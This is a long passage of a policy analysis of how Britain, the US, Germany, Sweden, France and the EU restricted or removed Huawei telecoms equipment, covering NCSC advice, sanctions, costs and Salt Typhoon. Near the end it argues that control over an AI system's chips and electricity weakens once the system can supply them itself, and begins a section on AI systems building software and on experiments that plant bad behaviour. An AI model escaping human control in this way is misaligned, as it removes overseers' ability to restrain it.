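Britain made the same assumption about Chinese orders and still allowed Huawei to supply equipment. The British and Australian governments differed mainly over whether an operator could contain a hostile vendor. Australian ministers said they had found no combination of technical controls that could contain one in 5G. Earlier networks kept their sensitive functions in the core, but 5G is meant to have very short delays, so some processing has to move closer to users. If the core and the access network merged, keeping Huawei out of the core would achieve very little. Senator Tom Cotton told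 the Defence Committee, which published *The Security of 5G* (2020), that American and Japanese experts took the same view.

The NCSC rejected this argument in unusually strong terms. In its part of the UK Government's evidence, it pointed to the international standards for 5G, which define the core and the radio access network as separate systems with fixed connections between them. An operator can move a core function closer to users without putting it on the same equipment as the radio. Delay depends largely on how far the signal travels through optical fibre, so an operator can choose locations that are both fast enough and secure.

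The NCSC added that 5G would need small transmitters on lampposts and bus shelters, where anybody could tamper with them. If breaking into one let an attacker compromise the whole network, British 5G would be too dangerous to build with equipment from any vendor.

This is a strong reply to the claim that separation is impossible, but it is less reassuring about what operators would do in practice. The NCSC itself regarded telecoms networks around the world as insufficiently secure, and the Dutch operator KPN had given Huawei's staff access to its core network without keeping records of what they did there. To contain a hostile vendor, an operator must maintain the barriers for as long as the equipment is in use.

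Simeon Gilding, a former official at the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's equivalent of GCHQ, made the most detailed public case for the Australian view in January 2020. His team had studied what it could do to a network if it could give orders to the vendor of the access equipment. It concluded that it could do a great deal undetected, and could plausibly deny it if detected. The NCSC objected that the team had considered only the attackers, not what operators and regulators might do to stop them. GCHQ, which also breaks into foreign networks, did not share Gilding's view.

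Gilding thought that legal power over a vendor would be especially valuable to China because hacking was becoming harder. The NCSC answered that hostile states were still getting into networks without the vendor's help. In 2018 Britain had publicly blamed Chinese state hackers for breaking into companies that managed other firms' computer systems, which gave the hackers control over those firms' networks. This shows that banning Huawei would not have kept China out, but access through Huawei could still have been useful to China, since an intelligence service benefits from a second way in.

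Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement, partly because the governments that excluded Huawei published no technical analysis. The NCSC published a lot of technical analysis, so outsiders could at least check its reasoning.

### The British restrictions of January 2020

The British government announced its own policy on 28 January 2020. The NCSC (2020) published advice on how it identified high-risk vendors and how operators could use them. The table lists its criteria alongside the reasons it gave for classing Huawei as a high-risk vendor, as they stood in July 2020.

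| Criterion | The NCSC's reason for including Huawei |
|---|---|
| Position and scale in British networks | It already had a large market share |
| Position and scale in other networks | None given |
| Quality and openness of its engineering and security | Low quality and opaque processes |
| Past behaviour and practices | No act of spying or sabotage cited |
| Resilience and continuity of supply | American restrictions were likely to affect its products |
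| Influence of its home state, that state's ability to carry out cyber attacks, and laws that allow outside direction | China could order it to harm Britain under the 2017 law, and had already attacked British interests |

The NCSC did not claim that this list was complete. But a supplier could evidently count as high-risk because of its home government, its size and the quality of its work, even if it had done nothing hostile.

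The NCSC advised operators to follow these rules:

- Use no high-risk vendor in the core, or in the systems that manage the network, identify users or carry out police wiretaps.
- Use none in government networks or safety-critical systems, or near certain sites that matter to national security.
- Buy no more than 35 per cent of the equipment in a 5G or full-fibre access network from a high-risk vendor.
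- Never use more than one high-risk vendor in the same network.
- Use a high-risk vendor only if the NCSC has designed a plan to reduce the risk from that particular company and oversees it.

In 2018, the NCSC had already advised operators not to use any ZTE equipment. Its plan for Huawei relied on designing networks so that pieces of equipment could not secretly work together. It thought the only sensible assumption was that the Chinese state could control both companies, so equipment from one might help equipment from the other get around those barriers.

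Huawei was the only high-risk vendor with an approved plan. The plan depended on HCSEC's inspections, so Huawei could stay in British networks only as long as HCSEC could carry them out. The NCSC thought operators should be able to comply with the limits within three years. Its advice was not yet legally binding, which the government considered "insufficient reassurance" for a national security risk, according to the UK Government's *The Telecommunications Security Bill 2020*.

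### Why a cap looked safer than a ban

In January the NCSC thought that banning Huawei might make British networks less secure. Only Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia could supply mobile access equipment in Britain at scale. The NCSC wanted each operator to use two vendors, so that a fault in one company's equipment would not bring down its whole network.

*The Security of 5G* lists the companies that British operators had reportedly chosen. Vodafone used Ericsson and Huawei, BT used Huawei and Nokia, O2 used Ericsson and Nokia, and Three had contracts with Huawei and Nokia. Without Huawei, all four would have to rely on the same two companies. If those two had equal shares, a fault that affected all of one vendor's equipment could disable half of the country's masts, compared with a third if there were three equal vendors.

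In 2018 a flaw in Ericsson's software cut off O2's services for several hours, although Ericsson meant no harm. The NCSC considered accidental failures of this kind the most disruptive risk to users. James Sullivan of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, told the Defence Committee that banning Huawei could increase the overall risk to 5G networks.

A 35 per cent cap limited how much damage a hostile order could do while keeping a third supplier in the market. If Huawei shut down all its equipment, an operator would lose up to 35 per cent of its base stations but keep its core and the other vendor's base stations. The cap also covered traffic, so an operator could not give Huawei all the busy cities and leave the countryside to a rival. But the cap protected less well against spying, since up to 35 per cent of a network's traffic could still pass through Huawei equipment.

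The 35 per cent cap on Huawei also meant that, in a network with two vendors, the other would supply at least 65 per cent. The NCSC had expected operators to divide their 4G networks about equally, so it was accepting more exposure to an accidental failure at Ericsson or Nokia in return for less exposure to Huawei.

In the UK Government's evidence, the NCSC called the figure "a judgment, not a scientific calculation". Two witnesses told the Defence Committee that it was close to Huawei's existing market share, which might suggest that the government had simply approved the status quo. The figure roughly matched Huawei's share at Vodafone, which had bought about a third of its 4G masts from the company. But BT had bought two-thirds of its 4G masts from Huawei and was building its 5G network largely on top of them, so it would have to cut Huawei's share nearly in half.

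At this stage the NCSC firmly believed that cyber security concerns alone could not justify a complete ban. The government still wanted to stop using high-risk vendors once other companies had entered the market.

### What the American rule cut off

The United States had put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, so suppliers needed a licence to send it controlled American technology. In its analysis of the sanctions, the NCSC explained why this had done limited damage. The restriction generally applied only to products with more than 25 per cent American content. Huawei said it had stockpiled the parts it needed, and it replaced many American chips with ones designed by its subsidiary, HiSilicon. HCSEC had begun to examine the altered products by December 2019, and the NCSC thought it could manage the changes.

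On 15 May 2020 the United States extended its foreign direct product rule, under which it controls some goods made abroad with American technology. Unless the American government granted a licence, the new rule prohibited two kinds of transfer:

1. Nobody could transfer to a Huawei company an item that Huawei had produced or developed directly from controlled American technology or software.
2. Nobody could transfer to a Huawei company an item that Huawei had helped to design, if a factory had made it with equipment derived from controlled American technology.

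The rule had no 25 per cent threshold. It covered chips that Huawei had designed years earlier, unless a factory had already begun to make them. Engineers need specialised software to design a modern chip, and the three leading suppliers all had ties to the United States. Huawei's move to its own chips had protected it in 2019, but HiSilicon had designed them with American and British technology, so Huawei could no longer get them made.

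The rule also affected HCSEC. Huawei owned the centre through its British subsidiary, which was on the Entity List. As the NCSC understood the rule, Huawei could no longer send the centre in Banbury affected products or the designs and binaries its inspectors needed. GCHQ had wanted the inspectors inside Huawei for better access, but being part of Huawei now put that access at risk.

The NCSC was trying to move HCSEC into a separate company that would not be on the list. The move might have allowed deliveries to resume, but the inspectors would still have had to assess any equipment Huawei built without American technology.

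### Four ways Huawei might respond

The NCSC considered four possibilities, assuming that HCSEC could resume its work.

1. Huawei might break the American rules. The company said it would not, and the British government and operators would not have accepted it. The United States might also have responded with a stricter order that stopped Huawei from maintaining equipment already in British networks.
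2. Huawei might buy standard chips from other companies. Engineers normally choose the chips at the start of a design, so Huawei would have to rebuild some products around parts they were never meant to contain. Given the company's record on software, the NCSC doubted that it could do this safely. The United States could also easily tighten the rule to stop it.
3. Huawei or its partners might make chips largely without American technology. They would need new design software and new factory machines before they could make any products. The NCSC thought this would normally take decades.
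4. The United States might relax the rule. The NCSC thought this unlikely, and expected Washington to keep tightening its restrictions until they worked.

The inspectors' greatest difficulty was that Huawei might succeed with its own technology. Its new equipment would come from what the NCSC called "unknown and untested tools", built in a great hurry. The NCSC expected the faults that HCSEC kept finding to become more numerous and harder to repair. HCSEC would have to examine the tools as well as the products, and it could not recruit enough people to do both, so it would inspect fewer products. Even with enough staff, it might never trust the tools, because nobody had experience with them.

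HCSEC already struggled to establish what Huawei's compilers did to its source code, and compilers are much simpler than the tools needed to design and manufacture a chip. Huawei had previously used chip-design tools that other companies had written and many customers had tested. If it made its own, both the tools and the product would come from the supplier under suspicion, and inspectors would have less independent work to compare them with. The NCSC objected that nobody could reach a well-founded opinion about the result, but it did not allege that Huawei would hide anything in its tools.

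The NCSC also expected the rule to disrupt Huawei's supplies within 3 to 12 months, so an operator that expanded its Huawei network might later be unable to repair or upgrade it without using equipment that HCSEC could not assess. Huawei did offer to reserve five years' worth of equipment and spare parts for two British operators.

### The orders of July 2020

Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible for telecoms, announced the new policy to the Commons on 14 July. In *2020 Statement on Huawei*, Dowden (2020) told operators not to buy Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December 2020, and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. He promised to put both requirements into law. The existing ban on Huawei in the network core remained.

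The government went further than the NCSC had advised.

| Equipment | NCSC's advice | Government's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5G equipment redesigned because of the American rule | Do not use it | No purchases after 2020; remove by the end of 2027 |
| Remaining 5G equipment from before the rule | The existing safeguards can still cover it | No purchases after 2020; remove by the end of 2027 |
| 5G equipment already in the network | Keep it under the existing safeguards | Remove by the end of 2027 |
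| Full-fibre access equipment | Allow it for a short period if operators have no good alternative | Consult operators before deciding |

The NCSC treated fibre differently because Nokia was the only other large supplier. It would have preferred to exclude new Huawei fibre equipment too, but thought that depending on one company would be more dangerous. It warned operators that HCSEC might still be unable to approve the equipment.

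Nobody in government proposed removing all Huawei equipment immediately. The NCSC considered removing it from all fixed and mobile networks and concluded that this would be much riskier than leaving it in place. Replacing so much of the country's networks quickly would be "perilous", particularly when the new American rule had made other telecoms supplies less certain. It would also take engineers away from improving operators' defences against ordinary attacks.

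Removing Huawei from 5G was a large job. Vodafone's chief technology officer told the Defence Committee that all generations of equipment on one of its masts had to come from the same vendor. If a mast had older Huawei equipment, Vodafone had to replace that too before it could use another company's 5G equipment there. In cities, this could require cranes and street closures.

Dowden told MPs that a shorter timetable would increase the risk of disrupting mobile networks. He said the National Security Council, the committee of senior ministers that took the decision, had discussed going faster, according to an exchange reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *UK Telecommunications* (2020). He also mentioned the expected cost of up to £2 billion. A week later he told a parliamentary committee that he expected operators to spread the removal over the seven years but had not required them to, according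 to the UK Parliament's transcript.

### Lost verification or political pressure

The government explained the reversal by saying that the American rule had made it impossible to verify Huawei's future equipment with confidence. Sceptics thought that ministers had given in to Washington and to their own MPs, and were using the NCSC's analysis as cover.

Neither the defects in Huawei's software nor China's intelligence law explains why the government changed its position between January and July. Inspectors had found serious defects well before January, and China had passed the law in 2017, so the government knew about both when it decided to let Huawei stay. The HCSEC Oversight Board says it had no input into the July decision. But Ciaran Martin, who ran the NCSC, also chaired the Board, and the NCSC cited the Board's reports in its analysis, so the Board's findings still had some influence.

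The timing supports the government's account. British policy had not changed despite months of American complaints. Martin told the Defence Committee that the NCSC immediately regarded the rule of 15 May as "potentially a material change in the facts", and the government announced a review nine days after the rule. Asked directly, Dowden said that what had changed was the American sanctions, as Parallel Parliament records. *The NCSC advice over Huawei is convoluted but ultimately makes sense* (2020), a trade press article, also described the American decision as the only apparent reason for the change.

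The NCSC's advice also supports this account. It advised operators to keep the equipment already in the network, which HCSEC understood fairly well, and to refuse the redesigned products. If the NCSC had suddenly decided that Huawei was about to sabotage Britain, the installed equipment would have been the most urgent danger. The NCSC was also willing to go on accepting fibre equipment, which shows that it was weighing the loss of verification against the danger of having too few suppliers.

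There is also good evidence of political pressure. In February, 42 American lawmakers wrote to two Commons committees, urging Britain to reverse the January decision. American officials had warned that they might share less intelligence with countries that used Huawei. Ministers took that warning seriously enough to tell MPs in January, in a statement published by the UK Parliament, that GCHQ had "categorically confirmed" that public 5G networks had nothing to do with how Britain shared secrets.

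Conservative MPs were a more immediate problem. In March, 38 of them voted for an amendment by Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, to exclude high-risk vendors by the end of 2022. The government won by only 24 votes. Shortly before the July announcement, Duncan Smith and nine colleagues wrote to Prime Minister Boris Johnson to oppose any "unreasonable delay" in removing Huawei, according to Civil Service World's *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost*. When the government later brought its bill to Parliament, Duncan Smith congratulated ministers on listening.

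In his statement, Dowden linked this pressure to the order to remove equipment. He presented the ban on new purchases as the NCSC's advice, but he said the government had agreed to a timetable for removal, with a 2027 deadline, because MPs had asked for a commitment to remove Huawei from 5G altogether. Alan Woodward, a computer security professor at the University of Surrey, told the New Statesman that HCSEC had already vetted the installed equipment. Losing the ability to verify Huawei's equipment is therefore a poor explanation for removing what was already installed.

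A practical argument for removing the equipment was that it would eventually need spare parts and that the United States might one day block maintenance as well. The NCSC worried about both, but recommended building up Britain's own ability to maintain the equipment. Dowden did not use the practical argument to justify the 2027 deadline.

Britain probably banned purchases mostly because it could no longer verify the equipment, and ordered its removal mostly because of pressure from MPs. American pressure is harder to separate from either cause, because it worked partly by changing the technical facts. The US government had argued for more than a year that Huawei's equipment was unsafe, without persuading the NCSC. It then imposed a rule that made Huawei's future equipment much harder to assess, and the NCSC reached the conclusion the US government wanted. The NCSC's analysis could have been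 completely honest and still have been a response to American policy.

Political pressure and security analysis could both have shaped the decision. The New Statesman quoted a comment from the Financial Times that the security assessment had changed because the facts had, and that Johnson was helped by the conclusion pleasing Conservative MPs. *The Security of 5G* concluded that geopolitics had influenced the policy alongside technical considerations. But it is hard to know whether ministers would have followed the NCSC's advice so quickly if it had been unpopular.

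### Other governments in 2020

The European Union published its "toolbox" for 5G security on 29 January 2020, a day after Britain announced its cap. The toolbox recommended that member states assess the risk from each supplier, exclude high-risk suppliers from critical parts of the network where necessary, and make sure operators used more than one vendor. It named no company and left the decisions to national governments, so a country could satisfy it with anything from a few restrictions to an almost complete ban.

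The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) formally designated Huawei and ZTE as threats to national security on 30 June, citing their ties to the Communist Party and the Chinese military and their duties under Chinese law. Phone companies could no longer spend money from a federal fund of $8.3 billion a year on equipment or services from either company. The designation did not itself ban operators from buying Huawei equipment with their own money, but the fund was particularly important to small rural operators, Huawei's main American customers. The FCC rejected Huawei's appeal in December.

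Sweden imposed an explicit ban in October. Its telecoms regulator, PTS, barred companies that won new 5G frequencies from installing Huawei or ZTE equipment in important parts of their networks, and gave them until 1 January 2025 to remove what was already there. PTS relied on advice from the Swedish security service and armed forces.

Huawei took PTS, the Swedish telecoms regulator, to court over the ban on its equipment. In November 2020 a Stockholm court suspended the conditions that imposed the ban, and PTS postponed its auction of the frequencies. A higher court lifted the suspension in December, so the auction went ahead in January 2021. That June the Stockholm court upheld the ban. It gave great weight to the views of the security service and armed forces because only they had a full picture of the threats to Sweden. An appeal court agreed in 2022. Huawei could contest the decision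 in public, but the judges could not independently test much of the intelligence assessment behind it.

France avoided a formal ban. Since 2019 its operators had needed the prime minister's permission to use particular 5G equipment. Guillaume Poupard, head of the national cyber security agency ANSSI, said that France and Britain shared the same analysis of the risk, according to the UK Government's evidence. Later, in July 2020, he said he was encouraging operators that did not use Huawei not to adopt it. Operators that already used it would receive permits lasting between three and eight years. France could reconsider its decision when the permits expired, but an operator with a three-year permit might have to replace equipment long before it wore out.

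## What happened after exclusion

After 2020, governments learned a good deal about how hard it is to remove a large supplier from a national network, but much less about whether removal made the network safer. Nobody could observe how the same network would have fared with Huawei still in it.

### The British bill

When Dowden announced the ban in July 2020, he told MPs what each of that year's decisions would cost and how long it would delay 5G.

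| Decision | Extra delay to 5G | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of January 2020 | One year | Up to £1 billion |
| Ban on buying new equipment after 2020 | One more year | Up to £500 million |
| Removal by the end of 2027 | A further delay, with no separate figure | Hundreds of millions of pounds |
| Total | Two to three years | Up to £2 billion |

About half of the total came from the January limits, under which Huawei would have stayed. Containing a distrusted supplier was therefore expensive too.

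Outsiders cannot check these estimates. Warman (2020), a minister in Dowden's department, told Parliament that the government would not publish its modelling because it contained commercially sensitive information. Howard Watson, BT's chief security and networks officer, later said the ban had cost BT £500 million, according to City AM's *BT boss says Huawei ban cost firm £500m*. That figure is probably rough, because BT had given the same one in January 2020 for complying with the 35 per cent cap alone.

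Replacing Huawei equipment may have left customers with slower service. Ben Poskaitis, of the connectivity company NetCov, thought the slow replacement work helped to explain why London's 5G had fallen behind that of other British cities (Tarre, 2026, *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals*). This is one specialist's interpretation, and confirming it would require comparing individual masts.

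### Deadlines, extensions and silence

The UK government gave its policy legal force in October 2022, after consulting Huawei and the operators. In its response to the consultation, it said that the 26 replies had generally not disputed the national security case for acting. The operators' objections to two of the deadlines had more effect. A few companies warned that they might have to cut customers off if they kept to the original dates, because the pandemic and parts shortages had delayed their work.

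| Requirement | Original target | Legal deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Huawei from sites significant to national security | 28 January 2023 | 28 January 2023 |
| Remove Huawei from the network core | January 2023 | 31 December 2023 |
| Limit Huawei to 35 per cent of full-fibre access networks | July 2023 | 31 October 2023 |
| Remove Huawei from 5G networks | End of 2027 | End of 2027 |

The UK Government also immediately banned operators from installing new Huawei equipment in 5G networks. For full-fibre networks, the ban covered only equipment affected by the American sanctions, so operators could still install older designs within the cap.

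BT missed even the extended deadline for the core. It had removed 99 per cent of the equipment by the end of 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics' *BT edges closer to Huawei removal from core network*. The rest managed customers' data bundles and, Watson said, carried no traffic. BT was still building its replacement. The company could face a fine of up to 10 per cent of its annual revenue, or £100,000 a day, according to ITPro's *BT misses key Huawei kit removal deadline*. The government did not publish guidelines for enforcing the orders until February 2025, when the telecoms minister announced them (Bryant, 2025).

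Britain published unusually detailed reports on the faults in Huawei's equipment but has published very little about its removal, and the public knows little about how other operators have done. Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, collects information on their progress and passes it to ministers. In *Removal of Huawei from Core Network Functions by 31 December* (2024), Ofcom refused a public request for its report on the core. Asked later for a list of breaches by the four big mobile companies, it replied in *5G compliance* (2026) that it did not hold one. A minister told MPs in March 2025 that the country was on track for 2027, but would not discuss individual cases, according to Parallel Parliament's *Draft Electronic Communications (Networks and Services) (Designated Vendor Directions) (Penalties) Order 2025* (2025).

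BT's technology chief, Greg McCall, said the company had removed Huawei completely from its 5G access network and largely from 4G, according to The Mainstream's *BT CTO says Ericsson and Nokia stepped up after Huawei exit* (2026). BT had one of the hardest jobs in the country because it had relied heavily on Huawei for 4G. BT and Vodafone had warned in 2020 that each would need at least five years, and BT finished its 5G masts in at most a little over five and a half years. The operators' warnings were therefore fairly accurate, although they had an obvious interest in asking for more time.

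Ericsson now supplies BT's core, and BT divides its access network equally between Ericsson and Nokia. TelecomTV's *What's up with… Huawei, Bharti Airtel, VMO2* reported that Virgin Media O2 has awarded its latest contracts to the same two companies. McCall said that both vendors had improved a lot since Huawei left. But British networks now depend on two companies, much as the NCSC had feared.

### America's unfunded order

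In the United States, removal mostly fell on the small rural companies that were Huawei's main customers there. In 2020 Congress required them to take out Huawei and ZTE equipment, promised to reimburse them, and provided $1.9 billion to do so.

The companies applied for $5.6 billion. In July 2022 the FCC accepted about $4.98 billion of this as reasonable, which was $3.08 billion more than the money available. It could offer only about 40 cents per dollar of approved costs to the companies with first claim on the money. Some companies could not order new equipment without knowing who would pay for it, so they kept running the old equipment that Congress had declared a threat to national security.

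Each company was supposed to finish the removal within a year of its first payment, but the FCC granted many extensions. In May 2024 its chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, told Congress that nearly 40 per cent of the companies could not complete the work without more money. Some rural customers risked losing their only mobile service. In December 2024, more than four years after ordering the removal, Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion and planned to repay the loan by auctioning radio frequencies.

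The delay was caused mainly by a lack of money, not engineering problems. Congress had judged the equipment dangerous but had not decided to pay for its replacement, and the operators did not have the money. A government that reserves the right to remove a supplier later may also have to get the funding approved later, when the danger may seem less urgent.

### Germany's narrower agreement

Germany had more Huawei equipment to deal with. The consultancy Strand Consult estimated in 2022 that the company supplied 59 per cent of the equipment in Germany's 5G access networks. In July 2024 the government reached an agreement with Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica that left most of it in place. The operators would do two things:

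- remove Huawei and ZTE components from the 5G core by the end of 2026;
- replace the two companies' management software in the access and transport networks by the end of 2029.

The first promise required fairly little change, because the operators had already kept most Huawei equipment out of their 5G cores. The second left the Chinese radios on the masts but required other companies' software to manage them. This would make it harder for Huawei to give harmful commands through the management system, but Huawei could still send a harmful update to the radios, so operators would need to control how they installed updates.

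In November 2025 German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said he would allow no Huawei components in future 6G networks, and parliament made it easier for the interior ministry to prohibit particular equipment. But by May 2026 Germany and Spain were resisting a mandatory European ban. Officials from both countries wanted to keep the decision with national governments and feared retaliation from Beijing, according to Antena 3's *Germania și Spania se opun planului UE de a elimina Huawei*, which cited Bloomberg.

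### The European proposal of 2026

The European Union's 5G toolbox of 2020 was voluntary, and some countries barely used it. On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed to make restrictions compulsory by revising the Cybersecurity Act. The original proposal would have worked roughly like this:

1. The Commission, or at least three member states, asks for a risk assessment of a particular supply chain.
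2. The assessment identifies the most important equipment and the threats to it.
3. The Commission designates countries that pose a cybersecurity concern, and classes suppliers under their control as high-risk.
4. Once the Commission publishes its list of these suppliers, mobile operators have 36 months to remove their components from key parts of the network.

Free Malaysia Today reported that the proposal covered 18 sectors, including electricity, water, medical devices and drones. High-risk suppliers would also lose access to EU funding and public contracts. The Commission postponed the timetables for fixed and satellite networks. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that some technology would be banned outright and some would only be subject to safeguards, such as a requirement to store data locally. TelecomTV's *EC to crack down on ‘high-risk suppliers’* predicted that the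 act would have many loopholes and take several years to become enforceable.

Huawei objected that the Commission would judge suppliers by their country of origin instead of evidence and technical standards. Huawei described the proposal accurately, but technical evidence could not show what Beijing might later order a company to do.

Operators objected mainly to the cost. Antena 3 gave the Commission's own estimate as €3.4 billion to €4.3 billion over three years. In July, GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade association, put the cost at up to $46 billion, which Huang (2026), in *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear*, described as about three times the official figure. The two accounts only fit together if the Commission meant €3.4 billion to €4.3 billion a year. Its highest estimate would then be:

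3 × €4.3 billion = €12.9 billion

That is about a third of the €40 billion that 17 telecoms chief executives warned of in September, according to Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026). The operators have an incentive to overestimate the cost, and the Commission to underestimate it. They probably also disagree about how to count equipment that operators would have replaced within a few years anyway, since the ban adds only the cost of replacing it early.

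Member states also doubted whether the EU had the power to do this. Mondaq's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* reports that several asked the Council's lawyers to review the legal basis. They had some support from an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, who wrote in a case involving the phone company Elisa Eesti that each country decides for itself how to protect its national security.

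By the end of September, EU governments wanted a more flexible deadline than 36 months. Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*, citing a document seen by Reuters, reported that the deadline would depend on the level of risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives. This flexibility makes engineering sense, because forcing every operator to rebuild at once can cause outages. But it also rewards dependence, because the more Huawei equipment an operator has and the fewer alternatives it has prepared, the better its case for keeping the equipment longer.

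In late November, Politico reported that the governments had dropped the power to designate whole countries for fear of Chinese trade retaliation. The Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, in *ΕΕ* (2026), pointed out that the EU and China had recently reached an agreement on electric cars. China's chamber of commerce to the EU welcomed the change. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, complained that refusing even to name hostile countries would weaken the EU.

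Huawei would still face restrictions under the revised text. The EU could class individual companies as high-risk and ban or remove their equipment from critical infrastructure. It would also assess "non-technical" risks from outside the EU sector by sector, so it could consider what a supplier's home government could make it do. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act : l’UE renoncerait à classer la Chine* (2026) therefore described the Chinese manufacturers as still exposed. But officials would have to make a separate case against each company, giving Beijing a chance to object each time. At the start of December 2026, the text was not yet law and still needed the European Parliament's agreement.

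### Salt Typhoon

The first big test of networks without Huawei went badly. In the autumn of 2024, American newspapers and officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into several of the largest American phone companies, including AT&T and Verizon. Microsoft calls the group Salt Typhoon. By December the White House had counted nine hacked companies. The hackers had collected the call records of a large number of people, many of them around Washington, and had listened to the calls of a much smaller number of politically important people. They had also copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. American officials had warned in 2020 that Huawei could secretly use the police interception function, but these hackers got the wiretap data through carriers that used hardly any Huawei equipment.

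The Salt Typhoon hackers did not need a hidden backdoor. Cisco's security researchers reported in February 2025 that the hackers had mostly logged in with stolen passwords, and that in one case they appeared to have used a flaw in Cisco equipment that the company had fixed in 2018. In an August 2025 advisory on Salt Typhoon and related activity, American agencies and their allies listed known flaws in products from three American companies, Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks, and reported that investigators had seen no use of previously unknown ones. Once inside, the hackers changed router settings so that they could copy traffic and return later.

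The carriers' own security practices made this easier. Anne Neuberger, a White House security official, said one administrator account had access to more than 100,000 routers. Whoever took over that account gained access to a large part of a network without a vendor's help.

Salt Typhoon shows that excluding Huawei was not enough to keep Chinese intelligence out, but it doesn't show that exclusion was pointless. How much exclusion helps against spying depends on how well operators have closed the other ways in.

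Suppose that Chinese intelligence has a 20 per cent chance of getting into a network through the vendor, and that ordinary hacking is a separate route. If the network is well defended and ordinary hacking would succeed 30 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one route works is:

1 − (0.80 × 0.70) = 0.44

Excluding the vendor lowers this from 44 per cent to 30 per cent. If the network is badly defended and ordinary hacking would succeed 90 per cent of the time, the chance with the vendor present is:

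1 − (0.80 × 0.10) = 0.92

Exclusion then lowers it only from 92 to 90 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that removing a distrusted supplier is worth much more to an operator that already looks after its passwords and updates. They also support the NCSC's worry that replacing equipment would take engineers away from that work.

This calculation covers only whether an intruder gets in. Many supporters of exclusion worried more that China might shut networks down in a war, whereas Salt Typhoon was mainly a spying operation. American agencies say a different Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, had prepared to disrupt American infrastructure, again without going through Huawei. A vendor that supplies most of a country's masts might still be able to disable them more quickly and reliably than hackers could, though no crisis has tested either possibility.

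Comparing countries doesn't help much either. In August 2025 the FBI said the hackers had targets in about 80 countries, and many of those countries use Huawei equipment. But China is more interested in some governments than others, and countries that investigate harder discover more intrusions. In Britain, tough new security rules for every vendor's equipment came into force in the same month as the removal orders. Even if attacks on British networks fell sharply, it would be hard to say how much of the drop came from removing Huawei's equipment.

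### Huawei without American chips

The American rule of May 2020 hurt Huawei badly at first. Its revenue fell 29 per cent in 2021, to about 637 billion yuan, partly because it could no longer get advanced chips for its phones and partly because it had sold its cheaper phone brand. It then spent heavily to replace what it had lost.

In early 2023 Ren Zhengfei said that Huawei had found Chinese substitutes for 13,000 components and redesigned 4,000 circuit boards in three years. That March the company announced that it and its Chinese partners had developed their own software for designing chips at 14 nanometres and above. These figures are labels for generations of chip manufacturing, and a smaller number generally means more transistors in the same space. Huawei therefore claimed to have replaced the American design tools for older kinds of chip but not for the most advanced. Outsiders could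 not verify either claim in detail.

In August 2023, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a chip of its own design. The research company TechInsights took the phone apart and found that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had made the chip with a 7-nanometre process. Huawei was still behind where it had been in 2020, when the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made 5-nanometre chips for it. But it could again get fairly advanced chips, now from a domestic manufacturer.

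Network equipment was recovering too. In early 2023 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published an analysis of a small Huawei 5G base station in which American parts made up about 1 per cent of component costs, compared with 27 per cent in an older, larger model. Base stations can use less advanced chips more easily than phones can, because they don't have to be as small or run on a small battery.

The NCSC had expected that making chips largely without American technology would take decades. Huawei's recovery does not necessarily disprove this, because SMIC still depended on foreign machines. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that SMIC had used American equipment to make the Mate 60 Pro's chip. Doing so without a licence could have broken the 2020 rule, and a senior American export official told Congress that a violation was possible. Huawei may therefore have recovered partly by replacing American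 technology and partly because the ban on using it had gaps. The NCSC had also predicted that equipment made with hastily built tools would be worse. British inspectors had no chance to test this on several generations of new 5G equipment because operators were no longer buying it.

Huawei's chips still lag behind the leading foreign ones. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that leading factories use to print the smallest chip features, and it has never been allowed to sell them to China. SMIC therefore has to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which raises costs and produces more faulty chips. In December 2025 TechInsights found a better SMIC process in a newer Huawei phone, but it packed transistors far less densely than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. In June 2025 Ren said that Huawei's individual AI chips were a generation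 behind American ones.

By 2025 the company's revenue had recovered to 880.9 billion yuan, just below its 2020 peak, and 21.8 per cent of that went to research and development, according to TelecomTV. The sanctions had weakened Huawei for several years, but they had also given the company and the Chinese state an urgent reason to build their own suppliers. By 2024, when the United States cancelled Intel's and Qualcomm's licences to sell certain chips to Huawei, the company had far more alternatives than in 2020.

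Control over a supplier's inputs is strongest before the supplier learns to make them itself. The same would apply to an AI system that people hoped to restrain by controlling its chips and electricity. Foreign governments also have less leverage over Huawei as customers, because it now earns almost 70 per cent of its revenue in China.

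## Tests and incidents involving AI builders

AI companies already let their AI systems write most of their software. Much of the evidence about how these systems behave as builders comes from the companies, which have products to sell. Researchers have also run experiments, often planting the bad behaviour they wanted to study. Several unplanned incidents also occurred in 2026.

### How much AI already builds

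Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the American company's family of AI models, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's own software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines it can trace to Claude, and thinks the true share is higher because its tracing has gaps. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the outside group Redwood Research, disputed an earlier report that the share had reached 90 per cent.

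Google's chief executive gave a similar figure in *Cloud Next '26*, writing that AI generated 75 per cent of new code at the company (Pichai, 2026). The share had been 25 per cent in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Use elsewhere is lower. Fortune (2026) cited a study in the journal Science of Python code on GitHub, where programmers share their work. AI had written about 29 per cent of the functions from the United States.

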